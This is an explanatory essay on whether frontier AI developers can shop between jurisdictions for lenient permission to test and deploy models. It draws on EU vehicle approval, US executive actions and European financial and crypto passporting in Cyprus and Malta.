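# Jurisdiction shopping for permission to test and deploy frontier AI

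## What a developer needs permission for, and from whom

Jurisdiction shopping means choosing where to apply for permission because the authority there is more lenient, faster or cheaper. It is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply to it. Investment firms, banks and fund managers have chosen their regulators this way for decades. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, could try the same with a risky test or launch. Their success would depend on which steps require permission and whether other authorities accept one authority's approval.

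Suppose a developer has built an AI agent that handles people's bank accounts and wants to test it on ten thousand members of the public. The authority in one country refuses permission because the agent sometimes pays the wrong person, but the authority in a neighbouring country approves a six-month trial. What effect does that approval have outside the second authority's territory?

European car regulators have faced a similar question about whose permission a developer needs. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD Supervised, after testing it for more than a year and a half on a track and public roads. The EU had no common rules for such systems yet, so RDW used an article of EU vehicle law that lets a member state approve them as an exception. The approval initially applied only in the Netherlands, and heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*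 reported that a driver would probably have to switch the system off at the border. Other member states could recognise the approval individually or wait for an EU committee to vote. In June, the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), wrote that a few states had already recognised it, that Finland was still considering whether to do so, and that it expected the vote in October. Finland recognised the approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). The committee had still not voted by 1 December, when *Q&A* (2026), from the European road-safety group ETSC, gave 15 December as a possible date. The Dutch approval was therefore valid in only some member states for months. Tesla may have had ordinary reasons for going to RDW, and the long testing period suggests that RDW examined the system seriously.

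### Terms

The *home state* is the state whose authority licenses or supervises the firm, which for this approval is the Netherlands. A *host state* is one where people use the product but whose authority did not license the firm. Finland has been one since November. A *passport* is a right to operate throughout a single market with one home-state licence. For example, an investment firm licensed in Cyprus can take on clients in Germany without a German licence. *Mutual recognition* is a rule that each state accepts the others' approvals or test results. Ordinary EU type approval works this way, so once one national authority has approved a car model under the common rules, dealers can sell it in every member state.

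A *market-access rule* applies to any firm that serves a market, wherever the firm is based. For example, Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers a company in San Francisco that offers a model in the EU just as it covers one in Paris (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Passports and mutual recognition make a lenient authority's approval more valuable because it gives the firm access to other markets, whereas a market-access rule makes that approval less valuable because the firm must meet the same requirements whatever its home authority decided.

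In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University article, Marwala (2026) warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one place might move their work to another, though he gives no example of a developer doing so. He recommends a popular remedy, in which governments recognise each other's core safety standards and honour certificates across borders. This would spare developers much repeated testing, but it would also make a certificate from the most lenient certifier worth as much as one from the strictest, unless all certifiers applied the shared standard with the same rigour.

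### The steps of a model's life

During **training**, a developer's computers spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside it. The model has no users yet, so only the company and the data centre tie training to a place. States where either is located can regulate training directly. A state whose citizens will use the model later can only set conditions for its entry, and the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

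Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, still give a reason to act early. If a model acquires dangerous properties, it will probably do so during training, when they are hardest to detect. They want the law to cover large developers themselves (they count five to ten in the United States), with annual spending on AI research as one possible trigger. They see a problem with the usual alternative, a threshold of computing power used in training, because legislators have to decide whether to count failed runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. Two states with similar-looking laws could decide differently, so a model could be covered in one and not the other. Developers would also have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

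**Internal deployment** comes next, often well before any release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The model might write the company's code or run its experiments, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version will have and with access to systems that customers cannot use. The ties to a state are again the company and its computers, plus the staff. Without customer complaints or outside research to alert the authorities, even the state where the model is used may not know about it. California's and New York's laws mention internal use, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the EU position as an open question.

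**Outside testing** involves testers as well as the developer. Before launching its model Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A tester in London can probe a model on a server in Oregon. The British government can regulate that tester, but the American government can decide whether the tester gets access. It is unclear whether the American government intends to do so. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the White House's unpublished testing framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a host state could lose its chance to examine a model before its citizens use it.

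**Testing on the public** takes place wherever the users are. A car is tested on a particular road, but a software developer can choose which country's users to test on. The AI Act's exemption for early research does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer may also apply to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which it develops or tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. This step most resembles the case of the bank-account agent, since an official decides whether to admit the product and officials in different countries may decide differently. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that some developers will favour the sandboxes they think less strict. The prediction is plausible because it draws on experience with other kinds of regulation, but it is not yet an observation about AI.

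**Release through a company's servers** lets more states regulate the developer than any other step. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls or rents, and people use the model over the internet, so the company, the computers and the users may be in three different countries. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what a national regulator can demand: identity checks on customers, output filters, rate limits, restriction of the service to a territory, and an off-switch. But the regulator's authority ends at its borders and does not cover a foreign provider that sells nothing in the country.

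Unlike a host state, which can close only its own market, a developer's home state can close every market. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national in or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the finding justified a recall, but it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including customers in Europe and Asia whose governments had no part in the US order. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company had as little as ninety minutes to comply and restored global access to Fable 5 nineteen days later.

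**Release of downloadable weights** reverses the position. Before publication, one company holds the weights, and its home state can forbid the release. Afterwards, anyone with enough hardware can copy the file and run it, and each copy is subject only to the law of the place where it runs. A host state can still act against local firms that build products on the weights, but none of the tools listed in *Beyond Training* works against a foreign state that runs the model on its own machines. Permission to publish, or the absence of a prohibition, therefore has worldwide effect without any passport or treaty, and no authority can recall the file. The American vetting plan may be lightest on these releases. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the voluntary review would leave such models out.

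### Licences, notices and powers to stop

A *licence* is permission that the developer must have before it acts. The EU requires this kind of permission for cars. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authorities check compliance afterwards, according to RDW remarks reported by Just Auto. On that basis, Tesla has offered its system to American drivers since 2020 without a regulator's prior approval. (RDW adds that the European software differs from the American, so experience with one is not directly comparable with the other.) Control can start long before a sale. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must send their trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before they begin testing. For AI products, China may come closest to requiring a licence. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank arguing against pre-release vetting in Washington,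 describes the Chinese government as holding a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

Under a *duty to notify or publish*, the developer may go ahead but must give the authority or the public certain information. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), New York's frontier-model law requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An official who receives such a report has not approved anything. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment team under Scott Singer explains that the reasoning behind California's similar law is that companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it.

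A *power to stop* lets an authority restrict or withdraw a product that needed no prior permission. The Fable 5 order used such a power through export controls, which are usually meant to keep technology from particular end uses. The Atlantic Council complains that the United States has no clear public procedure for restricting a model in this way. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give Washington express authority to block unsafe models, but the bill was still a draft in September.

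| Step | Ties to a place | Main kind of rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Company, data centre | Duty to publish safety plans in some US states; no general licence |
| Internal deployment | Company, staff, computers | Some duties to report; EU position unsettled |
| Outside testing | Company, testers | Mostly voluntary agreements |
| Testing on the public | People taking part | Licence for cars; supervised schemes for some AI systems |
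| Release through servers | Users, company, computers | Duties to notify or publish; powers to stop |
| Release of weights | Publisher beforehand, each user afterwards | Duties to publish; a stop is effective only before release |

Most frontier-model law in late 2026 imposes duties on developers and gives authorities powers to stop them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the three American state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The National Law Review notes that the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole supervision of certain systems built on general-purpose models, but supervising a system is different from licensing it. A developer looking for the most permissive authority will therefore often find no permission to apply for. It can still choose between supervisors or sets of duties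 by deciding where to put its company, computers or first users.

The United States is hard to classify. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that nothing in the section containing this invitation authorises a mandatory licence. The Fable 5 order followed ten days later. On 26 June OpenAI confined its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from this sequence that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation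 for American Innovation, a think tank with different politics, had already said much the same in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

They are probably right about the effect, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its flagship product has good reason to treat a request as a condition. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised its framework in August without releasing it. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote in October, so outsiders cannot tell which models need clearance or what standard they must meet. Developers also cannot shop for this permission. OpenAI could not have replaced Washington's answer with a more favourable one from another government, because the US government has power over the American company itself and its export controls also reach foreign users.

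## When choosing the most permissive jurisdiction pays

When a developer can choose between authorities, it can compare them with a short calculation. The gain from applying in a given state is:

*G = sV − C − D − M − P*

*V* is what the whole market is worth to the developer, and *s* is the share of it that the state's approval opens. *C* is the cost of the tests, paperwork and product changes that the authority demands. *D* is the cost of delay, mostly revenue lost while waiting. *M* is the cost of moving, such as a new office with staff. *P* is the expected penalty, which is the size of a fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. A valid approval can bring *P* close to zero, which makes jurisdiction shopping more attractive than ignoring the rules.

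The bank-account agent is again the example, and the figures are invented. Ten states of equal size make up a market worth 100. Every state accepts the strict authority's approval, but the lenient authority's approval is valid outside its own state only if there is a passport.

| Route | Market opened | Compliance | Delay | Moving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict authority | 100 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 74 |
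| Lenient authority with a passport | 100 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 90 |
| Lenient authority without a passport | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

With a passport, the lenient route is worth 16 more than the strict one. Without a passport, the developer only breaks even on the lenient route. The lenient route is the better choice only if its approval opens more than 84% of the market.

Most of the advantage comes from speed. The lenient authority saves the developer 15 in delay and only 6 in compliance, and moving costs 5. If the strict authority kept all its requirements but answered as quickly as the lenient one, applying there would be worth 89, and the developer would gain almost nothing by moving. A government that is losing applicants might therefore do better to hire more examiners than to lower its standards.

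Host states may be able to block a product even when it has a passport. If the chance that they close the other nine tenths of the market is *p*, the developer can expect 90 − 90*p* from the lenient route. This falls below 74 once *p* exceeds 16/90, or about 18%. Host states can therefore discourage shopping without blocking most leniently approved products, as long as developers believe the chance of a block is above that threshold.

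The 18% figure assumes an immediate, final block. If the block comes after the developer has earned half its revenue in those states, the break-even chance rises to 36%. Timing matters for AI because a developer may replace a model within months, and a slow authority might act only when few people still use it. The break-even chance rises further, to about 62%, if a blocked developer can go back to the strict authority, pay the 26 it had tried to avoid and reopen the market. Adding a fine of 30 to an immediate, final block would lower the break-even chance to 13%.

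### The regulator's incentive

An authority also has something to gain, because a developer that comes to its state may bring fees, jobs and tax revenue, while much of the harm from a bad product happens elsewhere.

Suppose a product would bring 100 in benefits to its developer and users but cause 120 in harm, so the ten states together would lose 20. The licensing state has a tenth of the market, so it receives 10 of the benefits and 12 of the harm. It also collects 5 in fees, wages and taxes that would otherwise have gone to another state. It gains 3 overall and approves the product, while the other nine states lose 23 between them. A state with more than a quarter of the market would bear enough of the harm to refuse, so small states have the most to gain from leniency.

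The small state might hold back to protect its reputation. If it expects to earn 50 from future applicants, a 6% chance of losing that business would cancel the gain of 3. But it faces that risk only if other states notice the bad approvals and are allowed to reject later ones. Real officials also have motives besides their state's income, although researchers have measured clear differences in leniency between American bank examiners.

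Officials can also be too cautious. The public blames a regulator for an accident it allowed but rarely for a useful product it kept off the market. An official who counts all the harm but only half the benefits would refuse a product with benefits of 100 and harm of 60, even though it would leave people 40 better off. If the developer could apply elsewhere, people would get the product.

The main argument for letting regulators compete is that governments have a reason to offer better rules when people and companies can choose between them. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people who can move between towns will choose the mix of taxes and services they prefer, which gives towns a reason to offer it. American companies can incorporate in any state, wherever they do business, and many choose Delaware. Critics feared that states would attract companies by letting managers exploit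 shareholders. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, replied that investors pay less for shares in a company with weak legal protections for shareholders, so managers who choose a state with such laws find it harder to raise money.

Both arguments work best when the people who bear the consequences can respond. Tiebout's residents can leave, and Romano's investors can refuse to buy. Similarly, a bank could pay less for an AI agent if it distrusted the authority that approved it. But if a criminal uses the agent to defraud someone, the victim was never the developer's customer and can't respond by refusing to buy. Competition between regulators is therefore likely to work better for defects that buyers can detect than for harm to third parties.

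*Regulatory Markets* (2026) proposes that private regulators, licensed by the government, compete to sell oversight to AI developers. The government would set the outcomes these regulators must achieve. Developers could then look for a cheaper way to meet a requirement but not for a weaker requirement, provided the government could tell when a regulator was failing.

### How states respond

Governments can change their rules once developers start to avoid them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game in three main steps. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, and the government then either tolerates any evasion or enforces its law more aggressively, for example by extending it to conduct abroad that affects its citizens. A company that finds the result too burdensome can still leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China when they refused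 to follow its censorship laws.

A developer will consider how the government would respond before deciding whether to comply. If it expects the government to tolerate evasion, it has little reason to comply. The 18% threshold is a simple version of this reasoning, in which the response is a block by host states.

*AI regulation* (2025) argues that governments and companies will have to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. If a government tolerates evasion, the loophole stays open, but if every government extends its own rules to foreign suppliers, developers have to satisfy all of them. In the invented market, complying with ten separate sets of rules at 8 each would cost 80, and a developer would skip any state worth less than 8 to it. Passports and mutual recognition avoid this expense.

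Lancieri and colleagues think states might accept their differences and some arbitrage, agree on common rules, follow the rules of one powerful market, or split into separate national markets. Merger control is an example of agreement. Governments had reason to bring their review rules closer together because a single country could block a large international merger at great cost. For AI, they expect what they call strategic fragmentation, in which governments insist on their own rules for matters such as training data and computing infrastructure but cooperate selectively elsewhere. They think neither worldwide harmonisation nor a worldwide spread of the EU's rules is likely in the near future.

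The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread the Brussels effect. A company that needs its European customers must follow EU rules, and it may apply them everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than several. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* lists fields where Bradford has documented the effect, including competition policy, environmental standards and data protection. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

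The Brussels effect would make shopping less profitable because a lenient authority can't save a developer money it has to spend anyway. But the developer can still gain by launching sooner. Suppose the developer in the invented example must meet the strict requirements in full, at a cost of 8, but can launch as soon as the lenient authority agrees. It nets 84, compared with 74 if it doesn't move. If it also has to wait for the strict authority's checks, it nets only 69 and has no reason to move.

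AI developers may not prefer to offer a single version in every country. Training a separate frontier model for each country would be extremely expensive, so one country's rule about training could affect users everywhere. But a company can much more easily turn off a feature or add a filter in one country. Safety paperwork could be specific to one jurisdiction or shared across several. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team that must decide whether to write its safety report for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators could also accept.

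### Evidence that could separate these views

An authority can be popular without being lax. If developers crowd into a few sandboxes, as *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* predicts, the busiest might attract them because it has the weakest standards or because it has the best staff.

Following similar products after approval would be more useful. If products approved by the popular authority caused more harm in host states than those approved elsewhere, this would support the fear of a race to the bottom. If they reached the market sooner and caused no more harm, Tiebout's and Romano's side would have the better case. Researchers could also check whether an authority is more lenient towards products that people will mostly use abroad. An authority that was simply more efficient would have no reason to make that distinction. There is little evidence of either kind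 for frontier AI so far, because most of the laws do not involve approval.

There is more evidence on the Brussels effect, which predicts that companies will keep the same safeguards in countries that do not require them. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation finding that 47% of companies citing the AI Act in their governance disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. Of the 2,973 companies the foundation studied, 13% had a formal AI governance framework and 53% of those cited the Act, so the 47% amounts to roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Many of them do substantial business in the EU and may have to follow the Act there anyway. Citing the Act also does not show that a company applies it to customers outside the EU.

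The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that American firms facing earlier EU digital laws sometimes redesigned only their European services. Other companies keep products out of a market, at least for a time. Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that in June 2026 Apple withheld its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU and gave no date for its arrival. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals.

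Governments have not widely copied the AI Act either. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found two AI laws in Peru that resemble it and similar drafts in Canada and Brazil, but little else.

The best figures on delay come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 large language models covering June 2018 to May 2026 (Euronews, 2026). *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that 11% of these models reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, accounted for most of the regulatory delays. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

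These results suggest that developers usually launch in Europe on time despite its rules, and that unclear rules can hinder them as much as strict ones. They do not show why a company delayed in a particular case. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of slowing their launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent.

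### Arbitrage as an argument against regulation

Industry groups often warn that strict rules will drive developers away. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, by the app makers' trade association ACT, predicts that capital and talent "will migrate to more innovation-friendly jurisdictions" if the United States follows the EU's example. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI told the British government in April 2025 that companies consider regulatory clarity and ease of compliance when deciding where to train models. It is less clear whether American developers could leave.

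Others argue that regulation will benefit foreign competitors even if no company relocates. In a submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) wrote that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" created by American state laws, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Abiri presents this as a warning that development will move to places with minimal oversight, but the passage does not mention relocation. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) extends the argument to other countries' rules for large American technology firms, saying these rules divert engineers and capital into compliance.

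If Chinese companies escape a law, one solution is to enforce it against everyone who sells in the market, though this would be difficult for downloadable models. Repealing the law would also treat the companies equally, but it would remove the protection.

Abiri's article replies to the broader claim that countries must give up safety rules to win an AI race. It argues that this claim depends on three assumptions: a lead gained through deregulation will last, regulation slows developers substantially, and arriving first adds more security than removing safeguards takes away. Abiri challenges the first by noting that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Such a short-lived lead is a good reason for a government not to give up safety rules to get a few months ahead. It matters less to a company,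 which might earn a lot from launching a few months before its competitors and so could still want a lenient authority.

The evidence on delay is more relevant. Abiri points out that Chinese developers have faced mandatory security assessments since 2023 and that one delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. Regulation can also become faster without being abolished. The US Food and Drug Administration's median drug review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law introduced user fees and later reforms followed. In Britain, the financial regulator's sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Firms that successfully completed its tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but this comparison is weaker evidence because promising firms may have been more likely both to pass the tests and to attract investment. Abiri accepts that badly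 designed rules can be expensive and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

The largest developers no longer argue only for lighter rules. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in early December 2026. These requests are compatible with worries about arbitrage, because a company that plans to take expensive precautions benefits if its competitors must take them too.

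Threats to leave may also influence governments even if no company moves. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that critics see the EU's recent softening of its AI rules as a surrender to lobbying, while others see it as an attempt to protect citizens without driving developers away. If the second view is even partly right, counting relocations will understate the effect of regulatory arbitrage, because a government that relaxes its rules early enough removes developers' reason to leave.

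## The European passport for investment and crypto firms

As in the invented market, the EU lets investment firms and, since the end of 2024, crypto firms operate in every member state with one approval. This right is called a passport. MiFID II sets the procedure for investment firms, and MiCA sets it for companies that trade, store or advise on crypto-assets such as bitcoin. National authorities grant the licences. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, reviews their work and tries to bring their standards closer together.

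### From one licence to the whole market

An investment firm applies for a licence in the state where it has its registered office, and its head office must be there too. The authority must tell the firm its decision within six months of receiving a complete application. Once licensed, the firm tells the same authority which other states it wants to enter and what it will offer there. Under the passport rule in ESMA's *Article 34*, the home authority has one month to forward this information to the host authority, and the firm may then start. The host authority does not approve the firm's entry, and its state may not add requirements on any matter that MiFID II already covers.

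MiCA sets shorter time limits and requires a weaker tie to the home state. According to the copy of the law in micawtf's *Article 59*, a crypto firm must carry out at least part of its services in the state where it has its registered office, but its effective management can be anywhere in the EU. micawtf's *Article 63* gives the authority 25 working days to check that the application is complete. Under ESMA's *Article 65*, a firm that wants to sell in other EU states may start there from the 15th calendar day, at the latest, after it submits its list of countries. Because the 15 days run from the firm's own submission, it can lawfully start even if the home authority is late in sending the notice.

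| Step | Investment firm (MiFID II) | Crypto firm (MiCA) |
|---|---|---|
| Place of application | State of registered office and head office (Article 5) | State of registered office (Article 59) |
| Check for completeness | No separate limit | 25 working days (Article 63) |
| Decision on a complete application | 6 months (Article 7) | 40 working days (Article 63) |
| Notice to host states | 1 month (Article 34) | 10 working days (Article 65) |
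| Start abroad | Once the home authority has forwarded the notice | When the firm hears that the notice has gone out, or on day 15 at the latest |
| Supervisor of online sales abroad | Home authority | Home authority |

If the authorities took all the time allowed but never paused to ask questions, an investment firm could start selling abroad seven months after filing a complete application, and a crypto firm in less than three months.

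The home authority remains responsible for what the firm does in other countries. If an investment firm opens a branch abroad, the host authority supervises how the branch treats local customers, but an online broker can serve customers abroad without one. The host authority can pass on complaints and evidence, and in some circumstances it can take precautionary measures of its own. Lawmakers left crypto licensing to national authorities because the firms were still relatively small, according to a recital of MiCA reproduced by Springlex (2023). The European Commission has since proposed moving it to ESMA.

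### Retail brokers in Cyprus

Online brokers based in Cyprus have used the MiFID passport on a large scale. Many sell contracts for difference (CFDs), which pay the client the change in the price of an asset, such as a share or currency, without the client ever owning it. The client deposits only a fraction of the sum at stake. If that sum is a hundred times the deposit, a 1% move against the client wipes out the deposit. Some brokers also sold binary options, which pay a fixed amount if the client correctly predicts whether a price will rise or fall, and nothing otherwise.

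National regulators found that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money on CFDs, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client. ESMA published these figures in March 2018, when it announced EU-wide restrictions. It banned the sale of binary options to retail clients from July. From August it capped their CFD positions at 2 to 30 times the deposit, depending on the asset, and made brokers absorb any loss beyond the money in a client's CFD account. ESMA renewed these temporary measures every three months until 2019, by which time most national authorities had adopted their own.

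The restrictions applied to the product in every member state, so a broker could not avoid them by holding a licence from a more lenient authority. ESMA also did not need to prove that the Cypriot regulator, CySEC, had licensed anyone improperly. But the loss rates came from several countries, and they do not show that clients of Cypriot brokers did worse than other CFD traders.

ESMA's *Peer review on supervision of cross-border activities of investment firms* (2022) compared six national authorities, including CySEC, over the two years to August 2020. The reviewers sent questionnaires, held remote visits and read samples of each authority's files. CySEC was supervising 239 investment firms. Of these, 230 had given notice that they would use the passport, 164 were serving clients abroad and 45 had more than 300 clients abroad. Thirteen staff handled ongoing supervision and investigations.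 Each officer in charge of ongoing supervision had to monitor about 30 firms that CySEC had classed as high or medium-high risk.

The reviewers described CySEC's interventions as "too little and/or too late". It generally acted only after a firm had seriously broken the rules, and then often asked for a revised policy or suspended the firm for a few weeks without finding out why the problem arose. CySEC told applicants they could not use call centres to sell in the EU, yet some already licensed firms were doing so. It also could not show that its staff had systematically assessed applicants' plans for selling abroad.

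On some measures, however, CySEC looked stricter than its peers. It was comparatively active in using enforcement measures, and it was the only one of the six authorities to report rejecting applications, five in the period. The German authority explained that applicants usually withdraw when it signals a rejection is likely. The number of rejections is therefore a poor guide to how lenient an authority is.

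The other five authorities had many of the same weaknesses, although their firms did less business abroad. Most did not know enough about whether and where their firms had foreign clients, and they generally had no arrangements for monitoring marketing in languages other than English and their own. Some of the trouble in Cyprus therefore probably comes from having the home country supervise business done abroad, since any home authority receives foreign complaints late and its local newspapers do not cover them.

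ESMA followed the review with *Recommendations to the Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022), which called for 30 to 40 more staff across licensing, supervision and enforcement. ESMA also wanted CySEC to act earlier and, where necessary, withdraw licences from firms that behaved aggressively. According to Lambert (2022), in *ESMA*, the agency had never before addressed such recommendations to a single national authority. CySEC had to make every effort to comply or explain why it would not, but ESMA could not order it to hire people. Erazo (2022), in *CySEC Comments on Recent Peer Review Made by ESMA*, reported that CySEC welcomed the review and said it had long been aware of the risks.

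Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes follow-up report to the Peer Review* (2026) reports progress by July 2026, with new questions and checklists for applicants in Cyprus and much faster answers to other countries' regulators. ESMA still wanted CySEC to pay closer attention to a firm's past conduct when choosing a penalty. ESMA (2026) concluded that the review had improved supervision in general, but it was judging its own intervention, and the follow-up came four years after the recommendations.

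Cyprus has remained the largest base for this business. ESMA's *Report on the 2024 Cross-border provision of investment services to retail clients* (2025) counted 79 Cypriot firms with 3.6 million retail clients in other countries, or 34% of all such clients. The count covers firms with more than 50 clients in at least one host state. The Cypriot firms received only about 10% of the complaints, or about 30 per 100,000 clients, while German firms had 19% of the clients and 45% of the complaints, or about 250 per 100,000.

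These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that Cypriot firms still treat clients unusually badly, but complaints are a crude measure of harm. Firms report their own totals and define "complaint" differently. A complaint about a slow reply also counts as much as one about lost savings, and about 42% of the German complaints concerned general administration and customer service. Cypriot firms received 530 of the 769 complaints that named CFDs, the product that prompted the 2018 intervention, but this may be because they have most of the CFD clients.

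### Crypto licences in Malta

Malta introduced a licensing law for crypto firms in 2018, so Malta's regulator, the MFSA, already knew the business and some of the applicants when MiCA took effect. By 10 July 2025 it had licensed four firms under MiCA, which Cointelegraph's *Malta’s MiCA licensing comes under scrutiny from EU regulator* identified as the companies behind Bitpanda, Crypto.com, OKX and ZBX. In June 2025, Reuters reported that an unnamed senior official had asked how one of the EU's smallest countries could approve licences so quickly and still check applicants properly.

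ESMA's board had already ordered a review in April 2025 of how the MFSA had licensed and begun to supervise one crypto firm, according to Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations ESMA recommendations in peer review report*. The published report did not name the firm. The reviewers could examine a specific decision in detail instead of inferring leniency from the number of licences.

According to BusinessNow.mt, the reviewers found that Malta's MFSA fully met expectations for its resources and supervisory set-up, largely met them for its supervision and use of its powers, and only partially met them for the authorisation. CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process* quotes the reviewers as saying that the process "should have been more thorough" and should have taken long enough for a proper assessment.

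The MFSA had granted the licence while important matters were still open. Digital Money Box's *EU Watchdog Flags Malta’s Fast-Track Crypto Licensing Process* lists conflicts of interest, gaps in the precautions against money laundering, and unresolved questions about digital security and data storage. The firm also had not finished correcting problems from earlier enforcement cases. Years of supervising a company can justify a faster decision, but here that experience should have alerted the MFSA to problems that needed fixing before it granted a licence valid across the EU.

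In its reply, the MFSA emphasised ESMA's finding that it largely met expectations overall, and presented the review as confirmation of its seven years of expertise. This fairly describes two of the ratings but leaves out the one on licensing, which is the most relevant to jurisdiction shopping. A host state depends on the home authority's decision to grant a licence, because the firm can enter the host state within weeks of that decision.

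The review covered one file in one country. Without similar reviews of German, Dutch or French decisions, it can't show that Malta was more lenient than other member states. ESMA seems to have thought the problem could arise elsewhere, since it advised every national authority to pay particular attention to certain aspects of authorisation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025). The published findings also didn't establish that customers had lost money. Malta's anti-money-laundering agency fined OKX's European company $1.2 million in April 2025, about three months after the MFSA licensed it. However, the violations dated back to 2023, and nothing published identifies OKX as the firm under review.

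Existing crypto firms could keep operating under national rules until 30 June 2026 at the latest, and some states ended this transition earlier. The deadline gave firms a reason to prefer an authority that decided quickly, whatever they thought of its standards. The French, Italian and Austrian regulators publicly challenged the uneven licensing in September 2025.

### Did coin issuers move to Europe?

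A study of initial coin offerings looks at whether firms move when one country becomes stricter. In these offerings, start-ups raise money by selling new digital tokens to the public online. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in a report that the tokens of a project called the DAO were securities and that the ordinary rules for selling securities applied. The report created no new law, but it warned other issuers that the commission might take action against them.

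Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted offerings in eight world regions for each month from 2014 to 2021. They compared the change in Europe after July 2017 with the change elsewhere, so that a worldwide boom would not by itself look like migration. Europe went from 2.60 offerings a month to 18.67. The average for the other regions rose from 0.49 to 2.68. The study's main result is the difference between the two increases:

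*(18.67 − 2.60) − (2.68 − 0.49) = 13.88 additional offerings a month*

This calculation gives a larger result for a region that started with more offerings, because in a worldwide boom that region adds more of them even if every region grows at the same rate. Offerings in the other regions grew 5.4-fold. At that rate, Europe would have reached about 14 offerings a month, and the formula would still have given an increase of 9.3. Europe's larger starting point could therefore account for roughly two thirds of the headline result.

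Europe's offerings grew by a factor of 7.2, faster than the rest. Europe ended up with about 4.5 more offerings a month, or 32% more, than it would have had at the others' growth rate. One of the study's alternative models, which compares growth rates, also gives 32%. Europe's share of all offerings rose from 43% to 50%, a noticeable shift but a much smaller one than 13.88 extra offerings on a base of 2.60 suggests.

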